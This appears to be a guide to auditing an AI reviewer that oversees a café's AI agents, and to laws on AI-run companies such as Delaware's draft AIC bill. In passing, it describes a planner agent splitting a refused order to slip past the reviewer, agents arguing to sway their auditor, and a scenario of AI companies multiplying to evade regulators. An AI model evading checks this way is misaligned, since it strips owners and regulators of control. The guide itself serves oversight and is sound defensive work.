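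Next, the auditor replays past decisions several times each, giving the reviewer the same evidence and policy version. If the reviewer blocks a payment in four of five replays but the ledger shows an approval, the approval may have been due to chance, the model may have changed, or the ledger may lack something the reviewer saw. Replay measures only consistency. To learn whether the verdicts were right, a person has to judge a sample of the cases without first seeing the reviewer's verdicts.

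The third step is to plant known violations. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual ones, a wide variety of others and any known weaknesses of the model. For the café, the planted violations could include an invoice with a changed account number, an order for food that isn't on the menu and a contract with an unwanted renewal clause.

Planted cases can damage the live system. In one of Jing's tests, two operations reached it and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored. The café should plant most of its cases in a copy of the system, and any fake invoice in the live one should name an account the café owns. The auditor must also confirm that each planted fault took effect. One of Jing's faults stopped working after a software change, and the system's measured rate of safe stops fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, even though its safety hadn't changed.

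Fourth, the auditor samples approvals as well as blocks. Checking blocks can uncover only false blocks, because any missed harm is among the approvals. But a random sample of approvals is unlikely to include a missed harm. Of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, about 9,950 were approvals, and about 2 of those were missed harms. A random sample of 300 approvals would have a 6% chance of including either one. The auditor should therefore also examine every first payment to a supplier, purchases just under a limit, and approvals that came soon after a refusal.

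Fifth, the auditor traces each override to the person who made it, confirms it with that person directly, and checks that they had the authority to make it at the time. The auditor also checks the outcomes, because if most of the blocked purchases that the owner allowed turned out well, the rule is probably too strict. Some overrides won't be labeled as overrides, such as when the planner splits a refused order into two smaller ones that both pass.

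Finally, the auditor compares the ledger with outside records in both directions. If the bank statement shows 212 payments and the ledger has receipts for only 209, the other three could be lost entries, payments the owner made by hand, or theft. The auditor also checks each receipt against the bank statement to find payments that were recorded but never went out. Supplier statements show whether the supplier received the money, which the bank can't confirm. If $12,000 left the account but the supplier says it is still waiting, the money may have gone to someone else.

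### How many violations to plant

A reviewer that catches all 60 planted violations may still miss about one in 20. If its true miss rate is m, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer with a miss rate of 4.9% has about a 5% chance of catching all 60 cases. If the reviewer catches all 60, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases, all of which the reviewer must catch. A single miss raises the limit considerably.

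| Planted cases | Upper limit on the miss rate, no misses | Upper limit, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the auditor wants a 1% limit on the miss rate and the reviewer misses one case, the test has to grow to 473 cases, with no further misses. The auditor should set the test size and this rule for extending it before starting, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

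A small test will still usually expose a poor reviewer. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did on real cases, would have about a 16% chance of catching all of 10 planted violations, but almost no chance of catching all of 60. The café could start with 60 cases and plant 300 only if the reviewer passes.

The limit applies only to violations like those in the test. Three hundred copies of one forged invoice with different dates are closer to one case than to 300. If the café wants separate 5% limits for fraud, wasteful orders and bad contracts, it needs about 60 varied cases of each.

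### Measures that can mislead

Between audits, the café can watch a few figures from the ledger, but each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | What a good figure may hide |
|---|---|
| Share of planted violations caught | The planted cases are old, and real violations have changed |
| Share of blocks that people overturn | The planner drops good proposals after a refusal, so nobody reviews the block |
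| Number of escalations | The reviewer has started allowing doubtful cases |
| Agreement between repeated runs | The reviewer makes the same mistake every time |
| Time taken to answer an escalation | The owner is approving without reading |
| Differences between ledger and bank | Someone copied the ledger from the bank statement, so the two can't disagree |

COSO suggests setting a tolerance for several measures at once, because a model can't simply pass or fail as a fixed rule can. For example, if escalations fall by half and the share of planted violations caught stays the same, the reviewer has probably improved, but if that share falls too, the reviewer is probably letting more violations through. A sudden change in any figure is a reason to look at individual decisions, even if the reviewer seems to have become stricter, because a software fault can cause that.

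### Why a model update requires new tests

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. If the reviewer caught all 300 planted violations last month and the supplier has since replaced the model, the café no longer has evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The new model may be better on average and still miss a kind of fraud that the old one caught.

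The FRC lists several reasons to recertify a tool: an update that materially changes its performance, a new use, observed problems, revised rules, or the passage of time. COSO wants companies to assess a change before it affects operations. In one of its examples, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and an update to the supplier's text-recognition software makes the results worse. The team finds the problem in a quarterly check and restores the old version within 24 hours, but with checks that far apart, the fault could have lasted almost three months.

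Jing warns that the providers of hosted models may change them without notice, so the café should run a fixed set of perhaps 60 cases every week and compare the verdicts with the previous week's. For an announced update, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases and have a person check the differences, as for a policy change. Jing's models cost $0.22 per decision on average, so 300 cases would cost $66, far less than one missed payment. Most of the expense is in writing good cases and checking the answers.

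### How independent an AI auditor can be

An AI auditor can read every entry in the ledger, while a person usually has time only for a sample. The FRC points out that when an audit covers every item, the conclusion about each one may be less certain than in traditional audit work. For the café, ordinary code should match payments to entries, and the model should handle judgments such as whether a reason fits the invoice.

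The FRC says a model can usefully review another model's work, or even its own if its instructions for the review set different priorities. That seems right for oversights, such as a missed clause. But an AI planner, reviewer and auditor can all make the same false assumptions, so the auditor should get the bank statement directly from the bank and reach its own conclusion before it sees the reviewer's verdict.

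Independence also depends on who controls the auditor. If the chief-executive agent can edit the auditor's instructions, choose its model or cut its budget, using a different model family won't make it independent. The AI auditor should have read-only access and report to the owner or an outside accountant. It also reads text written by the agents it audits, and they may use some of it to argue for their decisions. Gupta expects simple, narrow audit agents to be harder to manipulate but reports no measurements.

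COSO notes that monitoring systems also need to be monitored. The café can test its AI auditor by planting errors in a copy of the ledger, such as a payment with no approval or an override by someone who was on holiday. The sample sizes are the same as for the reviewer.

A person still has to decide how far to trust the result. COSO expects stronger evidence about the AI when a person approves something based on its output alone than when the person repeats the check on some or all of the items. The café's accountant could let the AI auditor match every payment and then repeat the match herself for 60 chosen at random. If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the matches are wrong. She should choose the 60 from the bank statement, because a sample from the ledger would miss any payment that was never recorded there.

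## What the law requires of a company run by AI agents

An AI agent can sign a contract or recommend a dismissal, but nobody can sue or imprison it. No AI system is yet a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so the law attributes an agent's actions to a company and, through it, to people. Current law rarely requires anyone to review an agent's decision before it takes effect. The clearest exception will be the EU's rules for decisions such as hiring, which start in December 2027.

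### Directors of a corporation

Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Its corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). An agent like Luna could run a corporation's daily business but couldn't sit on its board.

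The board can delegate a great deal to agents. *AI In The C-Suite* describes the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts presume that directors acted in the company's interests and don't normally second-guess their decisions. Delaware's statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. It is less clear whether this protection covers a report written by an AI.

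Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* quotes the court's example of a breach, an "utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists". This standard is easy for directors to meet. A board that let agents make payments and never asked for a report would be at risk. A board that received monthly summaries from the ledger and acted on warnings would probably be safe, even if its reviewer missed an expensive fraud. These are predictions, because no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

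### Limited liability companies

A limited liability company (LLC) has no board unless its owners want one. The owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets who manages the company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that such an agreement could put an algorithm in charge. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki describes this as a way for anyone to confer legal personhood on a computer program, and warns that such companies could escape effective regulation.

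*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes LLCs without members (owners) as temporary and says it is uncertain whether they remain lawful after 90 days. An LLC whose owner leaves every decision to an agent is easier to defend legally, because many LLC statutes don't require a human manager. If the café were an LLC, its owner could therefore choose how much to supervise Mona, but would still have reasons to supervise it closely, since the café has to honour most of the contracts Mona makes.

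### When an agent's signature binds the company

A contract binds a company if the agent who made it had actual or apparent authority (The Innovation Attorney, *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*). Actual authority comes from the company's own documents, such as an operating agreement. Apparent authority comes from what the company has led the other side to believe. A missing human signature rarely matters. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

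Suppose the café forbids Mona to spend more than $2,000 without approval. A wholesaler that has already filled ten of Mona's orders receives one for $5,000. The wholesaler can't know about the limit, so the café will probably have to pay. The Innovation Attorney predicts the same result if an automated check fails silently and lets through a purchase beyond the agent's authority. The reviewer therefore has to block an over-limit order before it goes out, because an internal rule won't cancel it afterwards.

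The café can reduce this risk by telling suppliers in writing that any order above $2,000 needs the owner's confirmation. A supplier that ignored the notice would struggle to argue that it relied on Mona's authority. Apparent authority also protects only reasonable beliefs, so a customer who was promised a Cybertruck for $1 by an agent would have a weak case.

A company is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its AI agent for harm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). If Luna harmed someone's business in San Francisco, Andon Labs couldn't use that defence, though it could still argue that it had done nothing wrong or that something else caused the loss.

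### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill, dated 2 June, that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of company for AI agents to run. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking, and could sue and be sued in its own name.

The AIC's manager would be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware company. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If the member suspended the AIC's agents for more than 30 days, a court would have grounds to dissolve the company.

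The member must put in enough cash or liquid assets to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and hold a minimum amount of cash, which Delaware's Secretary of State would set. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. If they don't, the member has to add money, and the AIC can't pay profits to the member if doing so would leave it short.

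The draft's one-sentence rule on activity logs requires the manager to "document any action the manager takes in a signed record." An electronic signature is enough. The company must keep its records for at least two years after its part in the trial ends. The draft doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident or to include the evidence behind a decision or any reviewer's verdict, so the café's ledger would go well beyond what the draft requires.

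The draft also presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can work out, and that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC therefore could not easily excuse itself by saying that its agent had lost track of a policy, as Luna did.

### Admission to the trial and disclosure to customers

At first, AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt a company from particular rules. (This is unrelated to the technical sandbox around an agent.) The trial would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test.

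An applicant must describe the risks to the public and to its business partners, prove it has the capital, and list the rules from which it wants an exemption. It must also have a plan for winding down, including emergency measures to stop the agent, and swear that it can terminate the agent. The office running the trial has ten business days to make a recommendation. A committee with ten voting members must normally decide within 30 days of the application, and nobody can appeal its decision. Any agency that administers a rule can refuse an exemption from it.

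Under the proposal, the Secretary of State would run the trial, recommend which applicants to admit, chair the committee that decides, and appoint two of its members. The Secretary would therefore have a large part in both recommending and approving companies. The Secretary couldn't admit a company alone, however, because the committee also includes the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice.

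Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose:

- the member's name and contact details, and its registration number
- that the state has authorised the test but doesn't endorse it
- that the member has protection from liability
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner
- how to complain to the state
- that any dispute will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery

Nothing on this list says outright that an AI makes the decisions, although the company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation.

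The draft also limits whom an AIC can serve. It allows tests only with a "counterparty", defined as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Under a literal reading, an AI-run café could supply an office canteen but couldn't sell a coffee to a walk-in customer. This may be a drafting mistake, since the same draft mentions consumer complaints. If it is deliberate, the trial would exclude businesses like Andon Market.

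### When the owner loses protection

The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. It would also be protected from claims that the AIC was only its instrument, as long as the AIC had adequate capital when the act took place. Even then, the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

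These exceptions are broader than they first appear because the draft counts a violation as willful if the person "should have known" that the law prohibited the conduct, so an owner couldn't always defend herself by saying she hadn't looked. A reviewer's records could help or hurt her. They might show that she took sensible precautions, but if the reviewer had warned her three times that the AIC was selling something outside its purpose, they would also show that she knew.

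The duty to add capital could weaken the protection much more. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC has $100,000 in assets and $20,000 in debts. A wholesaler then wins a $300,000 judgment against it. Liabilities plus the minimum come to $370,000, so the member would have to contribute more than $270,000. The draft lets creditors enforce that duty. The owner of an ordinary LLC would usually lose only the $100,000 already in the business. A court might read the duty more narrowly, because the draft also says the AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone.

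This may be the kind of problem that worries Ann Lipton, a law professor. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide the protection its drafters intend. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, by contrast called the shield excessively generous and poorly justified. Both could be right, since a shield can be too generous for an owner with few assets to pursue and too weak for a wealthy one.

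### No reviewer or compliance system required

The draft doesn't require an AI reviewer, a gate, a person's approval for any transaction, or a compliance system. It also has no rule that an AIC is bound to a contract only if a compliance system can prove that the agent had authority, although the Innovation Attorney describes the bill that way. The closest requirement applies at admission, when the committee must decide whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" its project. The committee can attach conditions, so it could require a reviewer in a particular case.

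It might even be hard for an owner to give herself a formal right of approval. Under the draft, the AI agent manages the business, and the operating agreement cannot change that rule. An agreement that required the owner to approve every purchase above $2,000 might conflict with it. She could probably get the same result by building the limit into the software, because the draft lets her change the agent's structure and abilities.

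### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026 the proposal was still a draft. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Markovic writes that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee, probably meaning the state AI panel that prepared it. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

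On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's part in the plan, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

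### The case for giving agents a company

The bill's main public advocates are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that makes AI compliance software. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, and that a ban would push that business offshore or onto anonymous networks. They say a registered company gives an injured party someone to sue, with money set aside and a log to examine. The trial would also give lawmakers evidence before they decide on a permanent law.

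The need for a defendant with money is a good argument for the draft. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for machines could let people hide behind an entity that owns nothing, and the draft's capital rules address this directly. But the argument is weaker for businesses such as Andon Labs' shop and café, where an identifiable company is already responsible for the agent. For them, the draft would mainly give the owner more protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join.

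The advocates also have interests in the outcome. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial, and has said that a new type of company would benefit the state's revenues, about a third of which come from company taxes and fees. Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, has built a "Supervisory AI" layer that checks agents' actions against their authority, according to The Innovation Attorney. Norm Ai could gain customers if the committee began to expect such systems.

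### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, have made the most far-reaching criticism. In the scenario that Markovic recounts from their paper, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the US or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them, multiplying in a way that people can't.

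Hoel and Aguirre also worry about deterrence. Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $100,000 but carries a 10% risk of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is only $50,000, so a company that cares only about money would break the rule. A human manager might hesitate because of the risk of prison. Prosecutors might also have to search millions of pages of AI reasoning for evidence of a company's intent.

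*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments can dissolve the companies they create. That works against a single company with its assets in one place, but much less well if the company can move its assets before a court acts. A government also can't dissolve a company that another country created.

The presumption about intent would spare a court from searching millions of pages for a motive. Delaware's draft would limit copying during the trial, because the committee would have to approve every project and one AIC couldn't be a member of another. But an ordinary LLC could own several AICs, and the draft sets no maximum. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the new type of company into permanent law if the trial goes well. Without the committee, only capital, paperwork and a $1,000 annual tax would limit copying, so copying matters more for a permanent law than for the trial.

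Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for its actions. They also propose a national register that ties each agent to a human supervisor. They acknowledge they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible person.

### Argentina and Missouri

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 that would replace the country's 1972 corporations law and create a "non-human corporation", which would not need human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter who is liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer if money-laundering rules apply.

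President Javier Milei defends the plan much as Delaware's advocates defend theirs, saying that a defined legal category makes AI-run businesses easier to regulate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing a clearly accountable person creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. The bill was before Congress in July, and Markovic still described it as a proposal in December.

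Missouri's SB 859, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, as Senator Moon introduced it for the 2026 session, would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director, manager or "similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. Markovic notes that at least four US states already prohibit AI personhood, but those bans don't affect an ordinary company run by software. Missouri's bill would affect such a company because it bars AI from these roles as well as from legal personhood.

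| | Delaware draft | Argentine bill | Missouri SB 859 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as manager | Required | Allowed | Barred |
| Who pays for harm | The company, and its member in some cases | The company, with a promoter liable for obligations at formation | The owner or user, and the developer if the AI was defective |
| Human role | A person may represent the member, but nobody has to approve decisions | Legal representative and, in some cases, a compliance officer | Owners must maintain "proper oversight and control measures" |
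| Status | Not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Before Congress in July 2026 | Introduced for the 2026 session |

SB 859 would also let courts pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary. It would apply to systems in use from 28 August 2026, so a company operating in Missouri should check whether the bill became law and in what form.

Under SB 859, an agent could probably still order milk as its owner's tool, but a company couldn't appoint it chief executive. An AI reviewer that can block a manager's decisions might count as holding a "similar role". It would be safer to name a person as head of compliance and describe the reviewer as software that person uses.

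### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use and has no category for AI-run companies. Most of Mona's decisions, such as ordering tomatoes or choosing a wholesaler, fall outside its strictest rules. Those rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and judging whether a person is creditworthy.

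Mona's hiring of baristas in Stockholm is therefore the kind of work the rules address. Luna dismissed a worker in San Francisco, outside the EU, but the same decision in Stockholm would be in the high-risk category. Having a person carry out the dismissal would not normally change that, because the Act also covers systems that only influence such decisions by evaluating people.

These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Few shops or cafés would need to worry about the later date.

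From December 2027, a business that uses a high-risk system will have to appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The business must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers before using the system on them. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

A business that builds its own hiring agent on a general-purpose model may have both sets of duties, because the Act can treat it as the supplier. The café could avoid most of these duties by letting Mona advertise the job and arrange interviews while the owner reads the applications and chooses.

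### Could an AI reviewer count as human oversight?

The AI Act requires oversight by natural persons, so a second model can't fill that role, however accurate it is, but it can help the people who do. For example, if 200 people apply for a barista's job, the model could flag applications that Mona rejected for a reason that isn't in the job description, and the owner could read those along with a random sample of the rest.

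The Act also requires more than a person's signature. Overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and must be able to disregard that output. A routine click, like those that let through most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, would probably not meet these requirements.

Delaware's more flexible duty requires corporate directors to have a reasonable system of information and reporting, and an AI reviewer could be a large part of one. The directors would still have to receive its reports and respond to them. Missouri's bill doesn't explicitly require a person to carry out its "oversight and control measures", so an AI reviewer might count towards them, but the owner would remain liable if the safeguards were inadequate.

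In a Delaware AIC, the member would owe the company duties of loyalty and care. A court might decide that care includes checking on the agent from time to time, though the draft doesn't say so. To be safe under all of these laws, an owner would use the reviewer to decide what needs her attention and make decisions about people's jobs herself, with the full record and enough time to disagree.
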